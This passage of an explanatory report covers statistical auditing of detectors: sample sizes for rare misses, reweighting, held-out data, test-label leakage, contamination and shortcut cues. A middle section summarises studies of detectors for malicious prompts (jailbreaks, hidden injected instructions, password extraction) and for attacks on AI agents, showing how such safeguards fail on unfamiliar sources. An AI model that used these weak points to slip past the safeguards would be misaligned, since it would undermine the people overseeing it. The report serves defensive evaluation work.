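A miss from a group sampled at one in ten counts as ten misses, and a miss from a group sampled at one in 1,000 counts as 1,000. The method assumes that the auditor knows these sampling rates and that every input that could have the property has some chance of being sampled. A single miss from a rarely sampled group can dominate the estimate. Four misses in the first group give an estimate of 40, and one miss in the second raises it to 1,040. Choosing inputs by a different detector's score helps, because inputs that the audited detector confidently misses are then more likely to be sampled.

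Redwood Research reweighted one set of labels to evaluate several detectors. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, a podcast interview, Ziegler says the team wanted to know how often an injury got through when the story-writing model kept producing sentences until the detector accepted one. Some story openings lead to injuries in most continuations, so the model might need 20 attempts, and the detector could miss an injury on any of them. A plain miss rate gives such openings too little weight. The team had already collected two labels for each of about 100,000 unfiltered snippets. By reweighting these snippets, it could simulate the filtered output of four detectors. Labelling each detector's output separately would have taken four times as many labels. The reweighting assumes that the labelled snippets include enough of the openings that often lead to injuries.

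Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a few human labels with many machine labels. A model labels everything, people label a random subset, and the subset shows how far off the model is:

estimated share = machine's share among all inputs + (human share − machine's share) among the inputs people labelled

If a model marks 1.5% of a million messages as fraud, an auditor can correct that figure using a subset that people have also labelled. If the model marks 1.6% of the subset as fraud and people mark 1.1%, the model overcounts by 0.5 percentage points, so the estimated fraud rate is 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.0%. This estimate is valid even if the model is inaccurate, provided the human labels are accurate and the subset is a random sample of the same population. The more often the model agrees with people, the fewer human labels the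 auditor needs for a given precision.

The gain mostly disappears when misses are rare. Suppose a model labels all 989,060 unflagged documents as irrelevant, and people check 3,000 of them and agree every time. They might still disagree with the model on up to 0.1% of the documents, or 989, the same number as before.

### Near-duplicates

The rule of three assumes independent cases. Suppose an auditor writes 300 fraudulent messages and has a language model paraphrase each one ten times. If the detector treats all ten versions alike, the 3,000 test cases contain only 300 independent results, and a clean test supports a miss rate below 1%, not 0.1%. When the versions are only partly alike, survey statisticians use this formula:

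effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of cases in each group, and ρ measures how strongly results within a group are correlated, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 cases provide as much information as 545 independent cases, and the upper limit on the miss rate is 0.55%. The auditor would normally estimate ρ from the data, but can't if the test has no misses, because the results don't vary. It is then safest to count each group as one case.

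Duplicates do no harm if they are common in the population and the auditor draws each input separately at random. If half of all real fraud attempts use one script, half of the sample should use it. Duplicates become a problem when the auditor selects inputs in groups, for example by taking every message from a few fraud campaigns or every reading from a few patients.

### When the detector fails and the makers fix it

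After a failed test, the makers will want to repair the detector and try again. Even if they must redo the full test and ignore all earlier results, a bad detector will eventually pass by luck if they can repeat the test as often as they like. A detector exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each time, and is more likely than not to pass at least once in 14 attempts.

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, calculated how much testing is needed for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. To show with 99% confidence that it fails at most once in 1,000 demands, it must handle 4,602 demands without a failure. (They assumed that all failure rates were equally likely beforehand, which gives totals exactly one lower than the exact binomial method.) If it fails once, the total rises to 6,635. After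 a failure on demand 1,000, it must therefore handle another 5,635 without failing. After a failure on demand 4,602, it needs only 2,033 more, because the long clean run before the failure still counts as evidence of reliability. Restarting the original test after a failure is therefore too lenient if the failure came before demand 2,033 and too strict if it came later. Each further failure adds to the total, which reaches 18,778 with nine failures.

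These counts assume that the repair made the software neither better nor worse. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the software. This worry is greater for a trained detector because a programmer can often correct one line and leave the rest alone, whereas retraining on the missed cases changes the detector's weights and might change its answer to any input. The earlier successes then belong to a different detector, so a cautious auditor would ask for the longer of a complete new test and Littlewood and Wright's remaining count. The auditor would also use new cases, since the detector has now trained on the ones it missed.

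### Failure rates too low to test

A test with 3,000 positive cases is expensive but possible. Some systems need failure rates millions of times lower than such a test can demonstrate. In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible amount of testing can demonstrate such rates. They considered a system allowed at most a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, or one failure in about ten billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take 1.14 million years on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once, and one failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate.

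They also considered having developers fix each bug as they find it and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after one bug fix to 0.08% after six. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Nobody could check whether the trend continues that far.

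Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But showing directly that failures are independent would mean measuring the rate of joint failures, which takes as long as testing the complete system. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, joint failures were much more common than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so a version is more likely than usual to fail on an input where another has failed. Likewise, if two detectors each miss 1% of cases and the same cases are hard for both, the share missed by both will be far more than 0.01%.

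Butler and Finelli allowed one exception. A system may be testable if it handles few inputs in use but testers can run it quickly. At a tenth of a second per test, showing the same mission reliability would take 16 days for a system that receives one input a month, compared with over a million years for one that receives ten a second. Many detectors qualify because they can process stored inputs much faster than new ones arrive. But testers must also decide whether each answer was correct, which usually takes the most effort for a detector.

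Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which the assessor starts with a probability for each possible failure rate (the prior) and updates it on the evidence. They show that if an assessor knows nothing beforehand and sees a system run for t₀ hours without failing, then

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If a system runs without failure for some length of time, the odds are even that it will run that long again without failure. Someone who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure has to test for a billion hours. An assessor who can test for only a thousand hours and wants even odds of a million hours without failure must more or less believe, before the test starts, that the system is that reliable.

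Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say they set no fixed limit on what testing can show, because that depends on the system and the budget. Others had read one into this argument, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. By 2011 computers were cheap enough to simulate very long tests, and they thought the main doubt had moved to whether the test equipment and its "oracle", which decides which answers are right, could be trusted. Auditors of detectors run into this problem early. If 1% of the positive labels are wrong, a perfect detector will appear to miss 30 of 3,000 cases, ten times as many as a 0.1% miss rate would produce.

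### Adding evidence from before the test

An assessor usually starts with some evidence about the system. Its developers may have tested it already, or built similar systems that worked. But this evidence is hard to turn into a full prior. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that the standard "neutral" priors add unjustified assumptions, which can make the results dangerously optimistic when failures are few. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor avoids this by stating only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then using the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable answer.

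Suppose the assessor has confidence a that the failure rate is no higher than a target t, and wants to claim that it is below a looser bound b. In the worst case, a detector that meets the target only just meets it, with failure rate t, and a detector that breaks the bound only just breaks it, because then it is most likely to pass by luck. After n cases with no failures, Bayes' theorem gives

confidence in the claim ≥ a(1 − t)^n / [a(1 − t)^n + (1 − a)(1 − b)^n]

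For a claim of a miss rate below 0.1%, with a target of 0.01%, the numbers are as follows.

| Prior confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.01% | Positive cases without a miss needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |
| Rule of three, no prior | 2,995 |

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) compared this approach with a classical calculation of how far self-driving cars must drive without a fatality to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The classical calculation gave 275 million miles, and this approach gave 69 million. The formula gives the same 69 million for someone who starts out 90% confident that the cars' fatality rate is one hundredth of the human rate.

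This partly answers Butler and Finelli. Prior confidence of 90% in a much stricter target cuts the test to about a quarter of its length, whatever the bound, so a claim that needs three billion clean hours would still need about 750 million. Larger savings require prior confidence close to 95%, and then the test adds very little. The saving therefore depends mainly on whether the assessor can justify the prior. A developer's track record provides modest support. By Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, if all n earlier projects succeeded, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so it takes eight successes to reach 90%. The calculation also requires the projects to be alike.

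Failures also greatly increase the amount of testing this method requires. In the road-testing study, with 43 fatalities and the same prior beliefs, it required ten to twenty times more miles than the other methods did. Even without failures, it can require many tests if the prior evidence is weak. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) wanted 99% confidence that a program would handle its next 46 demands. When they treated all failure rates as equally likely, they needed 4,602 demands without failure. When they kept only a few facts about that prior and assumed the worst about the rest, they needed about 40,000 to 47,000.

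Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, extended the method to classifiers that can make two kinds of error. Their example is a hypothetical monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. If the monitor makes no errors, the number of cases needed is the same whether or not the log distinguishes misses from false alarms. After a single error, an assessor who knows only that some error occurred can recover the lost confidence with more clean driving, but one who knows it was a miss may never recover it. This is because the evidence allowed for the possibility that a good monitor raises false alarms but never misses, and in the worst case all of the assessor's confidence rested on the monitor being of that kind, which a miss rules out. Recovery becomes possible if the assessor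 can show that even a good monitor sometimes makes each kind of error, however rarely, but it can take about a thousand times more clean cases than an assessor with the less detailed log would calculate. An auditor who pools misses with false alarms may therefore get a reassuring answer only because the log doesn't record which kind of error occurred.

Their bounds apply to the share of *all* classifications that are wrong. At a base rate of one in 1,000, a detector that never flags anything is wrong only 0.1% of the time, but it misses every positive case. An auditor who wants to bound the miss rate therefore has to apply the formula to positive cases alone, as in the table above.

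They also examined what happens if the assessor isn't sure that the cases are independent. Successive decisions in a car often concern the same stretch of road, so a long run without errors might only mean that conditions stayed easy. With any doubt about independence, the guaranteed confidence rose at first as error-free cases accumulated, then fell and eventually approached zero, because a very long run without errors became better evidence of easy conditions than of a good monitor.

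## What data must be held out for the test to be fair?

The sample sizes calculated so far assume that the detector performs on test cases as it will on new inputs. That assumption is false if the detector was trained on the test cases, and it can be false even if the training data merely came from the same source as the test cases. The auditor therefore needs test data that the makers kept out of training, and what the test can establish depends on how those data differ from the training data.

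### Random cases, whole sources, whole categories, later dates

Most developers set aside a random share of their cases for testing. In five-fold cross-validation, they split the cases into five random parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. Because the split is random, each test case tends to have closely related cases in the training data, such as other messages from the same fraudster.

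To learn how a detector performs on a new source, an auditor has to hold out a whole source, such as a hospital that contributed no patients to training. Holding out a whole category of the property shows whether the detector recognises a kind of case it never trained on, such as romance scams for a fraud detector. Holding out later dates ensures that every training case is older than every test case. With a random split, a detector can be trained on March's scams and tested on February's, which could never happen in real use.

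| Held out | What training and test data may still share | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random cases | Sources, categories, period | Error rates on more inputs from the same sources |
| Whole sources | Categories, period | Error rates on a new source with familiar kinds of case |
| Whole categories | Sources, period | Recall on kinds of case that were absent from training |
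| Later dates | Sources, most categories | Error rates on inputs that arrived after training |

The tests in the table run roughly from weak to strong, but a detector can pass a stricter test and still fail a looser one, because each test removes a different overlap between training and test data. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 4,047 sessions of an AI agent, some of them under attack, and grouped the attacks into seven families. They tested detectors on random folds and on folds where training excluded a whole family and the harmless sessions from the same servers. In their view, the random folds measure only how well a detector fits the collected sessions.

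One of their detectors, TabPFN, had an AUROC of 0.874 on attack families missing from its training data. They also tested it on 592 sessions from a different agent program running a different language model. Its AUROC fell to 0.662, even though it had trained on the attack families involved. The standard error was 0.17, so the size of the fall is uncertain. They traced the fall to one of the detector's 86 inputs, a count of file paths in the computer's temporary folder. The original program wrote files there in every session, but the count was zero in 57% of the new program's sessions. Detectors of three other types had AUROCs of at least 0.84 on the same sessions.

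An outside auditor usually receives a finished detector, so they cannot remove a source from its training data. They have to either collect cases from a source the makers never used or get the makers to retrain it with one source left out.

### What changed when a whole dataset was held out

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison between holding out random cases and holding out whole sources. Fomin tested detectors of malicious prompts. These prompts are written to get harmful content from a language model, to make it break its safety rules or reveal secrets, or to give it an attacker's instructions hidden in an email or other document. Fomin combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The detector was a logistic regression, which used a weighted sum of measurements of a language model's internal activity as it read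 the prompt.

With Llama-3.1-8B as the language model, five-fold cross-validation gave an AUROC of 0.996. Six of the datasets have an official test split, and testing on those splits gave 0.997. Fomin also held out each dataset in turn, training on the others and testing on the one held out. The AUROC over all the held-out predictions was 0.912. The pattern was the same with three other language models.

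| Language model | AUROC, random folds | AUROC, whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the rounded figures for the smallest model imply 16.9. The four models perform almost equally well in cross-validation, but two of them do much worse than the others on the held-out datasets.

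The effect on error rates varied widely between datasets. On ordinary company emails from Enron, the detector raised false alarms 0.8% of the time when it had trained on other Enron emails, and 17.4% of the time when it had not. On attempts to extract a password from a chatbot, recall fell from 99.5% to 79.4%. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 points on another dataset, and by 25.4 points on the worst. These gaps are approximate because Fomin computed the two figures for each dataset on different samples.

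Even two datasets of the same kind could give very different results. When each was held out in turn, recall was 91% on AdvBench and 43% on HarmBench, though both contain plainly harmful requests. An auditor who had tested on only one would have misjudged recall on the other.

Fomin's explanation is that the detectors partly learned to recognise datasets. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so any cue to the dataset, such as the layout of an email, also gives away the answer. The evidence comes in several parts:

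- A second classifier, trained to name the dataset a prompt came from, was right 89.1% of the time using the same internal activity. It reached 96.6% using a version of that activity split into many separate features. The cues were therefore available, though this doesn't show that the detector used them.
- Fomin ranked the features by their weight in the detector and examined the top 50. For 14 of them (28%), leaving out a single dataset cut the weight by more than half. With stricter or looser cut-offs, the share ranges from 14% to 56%.
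- Fomin removed the 16 directions in the internal activity that best identified the dataset. Accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, compared with 0.02 points for random directions. The signals that identify a dataset therefore seem to overlap with those that identify an attack.

This is good evidence that dataset identity affected the detectors, but it doesn't show how much of the gap dataset identity explains. Deleting the 14 dataset-dependent features changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin doesn't claim that they cause the gap. Some of the gap may reflect unfamiliar attacks. Single-class datasets don't fully explain it either, because five datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts had an average accuracy gap of 12.5 points. Fomin also tried seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on its sources, and none improved accuracy by more than 0.7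 points.

Holding out whole categories lowered overall accuracy by a further 2.6 points. Most categories barely changed, but accuracy on plainly harmful requests dropped from 71% to 45%, because AdvBench and HarmBench are similar and training on one had helped with the other.

Fomin pooled the predictions because many of the datasets contain only one class and so have no AUROC of their own. But pooling mixes scores from separately trained detectors, and if their scales differ, the pooled AUROC can fall even when each detector ranks its own inputs well. Such differences in scale would still hurt a user who applies a fixed threshold. Two other problems make the held-out results look better than they should. About 10.5% of the prompts were exact copies that appeared in more than one dataset, all of them harmless, so some "held-out" prompts were also in the training data. And when comparing language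 models, Fomin chose which layer of each model to read by its accuracy on the held-out datasets.

The study didn't test attackers who adapt to the detector, and public datasets may be easier or harder than the prompts a real product receives. Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor with a commercial interest in showing that existing protections fall short. The paper also reports that Fomin's detector does better than free products from Meta on several kinds of attack. But the main result counts against Fomin's own type of detector, and the code is public.

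### Choosing a version or a threshold on the test labels

A detector can benefit from test labels without training on them if developers use those labels to choose among the versions saved during training, called checkpoints. Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints, each with a true recall of 90%, on the same 100 positive cases and picks the best. If their errors are independent, the best will appear to have a recall of about 95%, but its recall on new cases would be about 90%. Real checkpoints share many errors, which reduces the effect, but developers also choose thresholds, settings and random starting points in this way.

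Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, looked for such choices in the released code of nine intrusion detectors. These systems search records of how programs, files and network connections interact on a computer for signs of an attack. Four of the nine used test labels directly:

- Orthrus and Velox chose their checkpoint by its test results.
- ThreaTrace used test recall and precision to decide whether to accept a trained model.
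- MAGIC chose its threshold from the test results. Its paper describes a different rule, based on the false alarm rate on harmless data, so a reader of the paper alone would not have known.

Four of the others did not use attack labels to choose their cut-offs. The ninth, Kairos, has fixed cut-offs in its code with no record of where they came from, and Moon and colleagues do not say whether attack labels were used to choose them.

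To measure the effect, they trained Orthrus and Velox 40 times each on data from two computers, CADETS and THEIA, and saved seven checkpoints from every run. They compared the checkpoint that scored best on the test with the last checkpoint, since using the last one requires no choice. The score, which runs from 0 to 1, is the largest share of attack campaigns that the detector can find at a given precision, averaged over all levels of precision.

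| Detector and computer | Checkpoint chosen on test labels | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Orthrus, CADETS | 0.526 | 0.280 |
| Velox, CADETS | 0.334 | 0.179 |
| Orthrus, THEIA | 0.565 | 0.274 |
| Velox, THEIA | 0.755 | 0.423 |

Scores fell by 0.16 to 0.33, or about half. To check whether training had gone on too long and an earlier checkpoint was really better, Moon and colleagues chose each run's checkpoint by the average results of the other 39 runs. These scores were within 0.04 of those for the last checkpoint, so most of the difference had come from picking the checkpoint at which each run happened to fit the test set.

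The better detector on each computer stayed the same, so the effect may not mislead someone who only wants to know which of two detectors is better, but it will mislead an auditor who reports an error rate. The effect was smaller elsewhere. The score fell in 26 of 30 configurations, with a median drop of 0.032. These results apply to the code versions the researchers inspected, and do not show how common the practice is in the field.

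The same audit found that MAGIC's training data include events recorded after the test period, so MAGIC's results cannot show that it would have caught the attacks as they happened. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that their own CADETS data are also out of chronological order.

The usual remedy is a third set of data, the validation set, which developers use for all their choices before anyone uses the test set. It must be large enough to support those choices. Some intrusion detectors, for example, use the highest score among harmless validation inputs as their threshold. If N harmless validation inputs and a new harmless input come from the same population, the new one exceeds that threshold with probability 1/(N + 1). With 10,000 validation inputs, such a detector will raise about 100 false alarms on a million harmless inputs. In one of Moon and colleagues' examples, using only part of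 a day's validation data raised the median number of false alarms from 2 to 464, with no change to the detector.

### If the makers may have trained on the test set

Many detectors are built on language models trained on much of the public internet, so their training data may accidentally include a public test set. If it does, Talwar's theorem applies, and the detector's answers on that set are enough to estimate its error rates only if a fairly small number of distinct inputs makes up nearly the whole population.

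A detector that has memorised the test cases but is wrong about every other input gives the same answers on the test as a detector that is always right, so the auditor must give both the same estimated error rate. Their true error rates differ by the share of the population outside the test set, so the estimate is off by at least half that share for at least one detector. When the inputs are long messages, which almost never repeat word for word, that share is close to 100%, and the estimate could be wrong by about 50 percentage points.

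The argument weakens when inputs repeat, and Talwar calls a population with enough repetition *amenable*. Let a_t be the share of the population that remains after removing the t most common inputs. The population is amenable if a_t shrinks to zero as t grows, and the faster it shrinks, the fewer test cases the auditor needs.

Suppose 100 standard questions make up 98% of the messages to a help desk, and the other 2% are all different. A large enough random test set will contain practically all of the standard questions. It doesn't matter if the detector has memorised the answers, because users will ask the same questions. Only the remaining 2% are unknown, so the auditor can find the overall error rate to within about two percentage points, plus sampling error. Word use is similarly concentrated. In a large collection of Reddit posts that Talwar cites, 10,000 distinct words account for nearly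 93% of all word occurrences.

This is less helpful when the property is rare. If one help-desk message in 1,000 is an attempted fraud, all the frauds could be among the 2% of messages that are unusual, and the auditor would know nothing about the miss rate. To estimate the miss rate, the auditor needs the *positive* inputs to be amenable, and fraudsters have good reason to vary their wording.

Memorisation also increases the number of cases the test needs. If k distinct inputs cover the population, the auditor may need roughly k times as many cases as with a fresh test set, because in the worst case a detector could make its errors on inputs that happen to be rarer in the sample than in the population. The auditor can check whether a population suits this test by listing the most common inputs in one part of the sample and counting how many cases in another part fall outside the list.

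New random cases with correct labels fully solve the problem, and the auditor needs no more of them than in an ordinary test. If labels are too expensive, new unlabelled inputs can help in special cases. Talwar's method uses a *self-corrector*, a procedure that works out what a detector should answer on one input from its answers on others.

Suppose each input is a row of on-off switches, and the property holds if an odd number of certain switches are on. The auditor knows that the rule has this form but not which switches count. For a test row x, the auditor picks a random row r and makes a third row by flipping each switch in x that is on in r. Under any rule of this form, the right answer for x is yes exactly when the right answers for r and the third row differ. The auditor runs the detector on r and the third row, repeats this with other random rows, and takes the majority result as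 the corrected answer for x. Since the random rows are very unlikely to be in the test set, a detector that has memorised x gains no advantage.

The auditor then compares the corrected answers with the known labels. A detector that memorised the test set but follows the wrong rule elsewhere will fail this comparison. Finally, the auditor measures how often the detector's direct answers differ from its corrected ones on new unlabelled rows. Adding this disagreement rate to the error rate of the corrected answers gives an upper limit on the detector's true error rate, apart from sampling error.

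To use the method, the auditor must know the general form of the rule and have enough labelled cases to identify the specific rule. Nobody knows that form for fraud or injury, so for most detectors the practical answer is to label new cases. The negative result assumes the worst possible developer, and Talwar leaves open whether reasonable restrictions on developers would allow more.

Auditors might hope to avoid all this by checking whether a model has trained on the test set. Available methods look for signs of memorisation, such as unusually high confidence in the exact wording of test items. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, point out that finding no such signs may only mean that the check was too weak. For a check at the usual 5% false-positive rate, the smallest share of seen items that it will detect 80% of the time is approximately

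smallest detectable share = 2.49 / (e × √m)

Here m is the number of items checked, and e is the average difference in the memorisation signal between seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation among unseen items. With e = 0.5 and m = 1,000, the result is 16%. If the makers had trained on 100 of the 1,000 items, the check would probably find nothing. The true limit may be higher, because the sample sizes calculated from this formula were too small in all nine of the researchers' valid trials.

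To estimate e, the auditor needs comparable items that the model is known to have seen and not seen, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial model. The signal also depends on how the model was exposed to the items. When Shihab and colleagues trained a small language model on test questions, exact copies left the clearest trace, paraphrases left a weaker one, and training on the answers alone left none that they could detect. These checks also rely on the probabilities that a language model assigns to each word, so an auditor who sees only a detector's flags has much less evidence. Test cases written or collected after the detector was finished are safer.

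### Using one test set for many rounds

Makers can also fit a detector to a test set without seeing the cases, if they repeatedly get its scores on that set. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an extreme version in 2015. Someone submits many sets of random answers, learns only the accuracy of each, reverses any set that scored below 50%, and takes a majority vote over all of them. On 1,000 test cases, half of them positive, the vote will be about 60% accurate with 100 sets and 79% with 1,000, but no better than chance on new cases. Developers do something similar when they keep each change that raises the test score and drop each one that lowers it.

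It is unclear how much harm this does in practice. Talwar describes studies in which image classifiers were noticeably less accurate on new images than on a benchmark that researchers had used for years, though their ranking barely changed. Some researchers conclude that reuse did little damage and that accuracy fell because the new images were different. As with the intrusion detectors, though, a stable ranking doesn't help an auditor who has to report an error rate.

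The simplest remedy is to draw new cases for each round, but these are hard to collect when the property is rare. An auditor can also reuse the cases and limit what the makers learn. Suppose the makers may try up to ten times on the same positive cases, pass only if the detector misses none, and are told only "fail" until they pass. Since the message is the same after every failure, it cannot help them tune the detector to these particular cases. The auditor only has to allow for ten chances to pass by luck, which means requiring 99.5% confidence at each attempt instead of 95%. Claiming a miss rate below 0.1% then takes 5,296 positive cases, compared with 2,995 for a single attempt. Using ten separate sets with the same overall guarantee would take 52,960.

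More detailed feedback increases the number of cases the audit needs. If the auditor also reports the number of misses, up to "ten or more", there are ten possible messages after each failure. By the tenth attempt, the makers could have produced any of a billion different detectors, depending on the messages they received. By the same reasoning, the audit then needs about 23,800 cases. Makers who hear only "fail" learn little about how to repair the detector, so they need a separate set of labelled cases to work with.

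Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2015. The auditor compares the detector's error rates on its training data and on the test set. If the two are close, the auditor reports only the training figure, which reveals almost nothing about the test cases. If they differ, the auditor reports the test figure with random noise added, and stops after a fixed number of such reports.

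## Does the detector respond to the property or to something that accompanies it?

Testing a detector on sources excluded from its training reveals that it relies on an accompanying cue only if the cue and the property no longer occur together in those sources. A more direct test is to deliberately use examples that have one without the other.

### One cue in two tests

Suppose an auditor tests a fraud detector on 1,000 fraudulent and 1,000 harmless messages. A web link appears in 95% of the fraudulent messages and 5% of the harmless ones.

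| | Contains a link | No link |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 950 | 50 |
| Harmless | 50 | 950 |

A detector that responds only to links, and not to fraud itself, flags 950 frauds and 50 harmless messages. It classifies 1,900 of the 2,000 messages correctly, an accuracy of 95%.

In a crossed design, the auditor makes the cue independent of the property by collecting the same number of cases for each cell, here 500. The link detector now flags 1,000 messages, half of them frauds, and its accuracy is 50%. The table shows the share of messages that five imaginary detectors flag in each cell, and their accuracy on both tests.

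| What the detector responds to | Fraud, link | Fraud, no link | Harmless, link | Harmless, no link | Accuracy, first test | Accuracy, crossed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Links | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 95% | 50% |
| Fraud and a link together | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97.5% | 75% |
| Either fraud or a link | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 97.5% | 75% |
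| Mostly fraud, partly links | 98% | 70% | 20% | 2% | 96.9% | 86.5% |

The auditor should report all four cells, because the third and fourth detectors have the same accuracy on both tests but make opposite mistakes. The cells also show how strongly each factor affects the answer. For the last detector, a link raises the flag rate by 23 percentage points on average, from (70 + 2)/2 = 36% to (98 + 20)/2 = 59%. Fraud raises it by 73 points.

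The first test would have exposed the link detector if the auditor had recorded which messages contained links, because the detector caught every fraud with a link and none without. But the test had only 50 frauds without links. Even if a detector had flagged all 50, its true miss rate on such frauds could still have been as high as 6%, by the rule of three. If every fraud in the test had contained a link, the auditor would have had to find or write some without.

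Overall error rates from a crossed test don't predict error rates in use. The last detector has a false alarm rate of 11% on the crossed test, where half of the harmless messages contain links, but 2.9% in a population where 5% do. To predict its performance elsewhere, the auditor weights each cell's error rate by how common that cell is there.

Some cues are real evidence. In the University of Washington Allen School's account of research on COVID-19 detectors (2021), Alex DeGrave gives the example of a detector that infers from an X-ray that a patient is old, and therefore more likely to have the disease. The inference isn't wrong, but a doctor would expect the detector to have found signs of disease in the lungs, and might already have taken the patient's age into account.

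### Pairs that differ in one respect

Auditors can often fill the missing cells by editing existing cases. In one type of minimal pair, only the property changes, as in Tuzhykov's harmful messages and their versions without the demand for money. The detector should give different answers to the two texts. A detector that responds only to something the edit left unchanged, such as the topic, gives the same answer to both, so it gets half of the texts right but none of the pairs. Auditors should therefore count the pairs in which the detector gets both texts right, not the individual texts.

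The other type of pair changes the cue and keeps the property, for example by removing the link from a fraudulent message. The detector's answer should stay the same. An auditor needs both types, because a detector that never flags anything passes every pair of the second type.

It helps to compare the scores as well as the flags. If removing a link lowers a score from 0.95 to 0.75 and the threshold is 0.7, the flag stays, but the link still matters because the same drop would remove the flag from a case closer to the threshold.

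An edit can introduce a new cue. For example, deleting a demand for money also shortens the message, and pasting a patch into an image leaves edges. As a control, the auditor can make edits of the same size that affect neither the property nor the suspected cue, and measure how much the score changes. Someone also has to check that each edited case has the intended label.

### Suites with a group of cases for each function

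A functional suite extends this to many suspected weaknesses at once. Paul Röttger and colleagues published a well-known example in 2021, HateCheck, which tests detectors of hate speech in English. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed people who work on online hate at civil society organisations, and listed 29 functions that a detector should perform. Eighteen cover hateful messages, such as threats, slurs and hate with altered spelling. The other eleven cover harmless messages that resemble hateful ones, such as a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it, or a slur that members of the targeted group use about themselves. These belong in the cell where the cue is present and the property is absent.

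The suite has 3,728 short messages. The researchers made most of them by inserting the names of seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people, into templates. They tested two detectors built on the language model BERT and two commercial services.

Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit, classified 89.5% of the hateful messages correctly but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. It often flagged people who were condemning hate. SiftNinja, the other service, classified only 9.0% of the hateful messages correctly but 86.6% of the harmless ones. The BERT detectors' performance also varied with the group named in the message. The researchers concluded that the detectors relied too heavily on certain keywords.

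HateCheck's overall percentages depend on how many cases of each kind the researchers chose to include, so they are not error rates for any real population. The suite is more useful for finding faults than for showing that there are none. Each function has about 130 cases on average, and many of these are the same sentence with a different group's name, so passing every case for one function supports only a weak bound on the miss rate. The template sentences are also simpler than most real messages. Jin, Wanner and Shvets addressed this in 2024 with GPT-HateCheck, using a language model to write more varied cases and a second model to check them. The new cases exposed weaknesses that the original suite had missed.

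### What the COVID-19 detectors used

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported that their detectors could recognise the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained detectors in the same way to find out what such detectors learn.

They built their first dataset the same way the published studies had. The 408 positive images came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and the 112,120 negative images all came from one American hospital. Any difference between the two sources therefore separated positive from negative perfectly. In the second dataset, both classes came from the same region of Spain, with 1,596 positive images from several hospitals and 96,270 negative images from one.

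Detectors trained on either dataset did well on unseen images from that dataset and poorly on images from the other. Those trained on the first lost half of their predictive performance, which probably means half of their margin above chance. The Allen School account says that accuracy fell by half, but halving a high AUROC would leave it near chance, and the researchers argue that part of the performance on the other hospitals' images was real.

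Such a drop can have other causes. Images in scientific papers tend to show obvious disease, whereas the Spanish patients were labelled by laboratory tests and might have had clear lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison counting only the patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The drop remained, as it did when they used simpler models.

They then looked for the cues themselves, starting with saliency maps, which colour each pixel by how much it contributed to the score. Their method compares an image x with reference images x′, in this case negative images from the training data. It blends each reference image gradually into x and measures how sensitive the score f is to each pixel along the way:

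importance of pixel i = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the slope taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

The average is over reference images and over blends α from 0 to 1. The maps often highlighted the lungs, but also the image edges, the diaphragm and the laterality markers (letters that identify the left or right side of the body). The style of these markers differed between the two sources.

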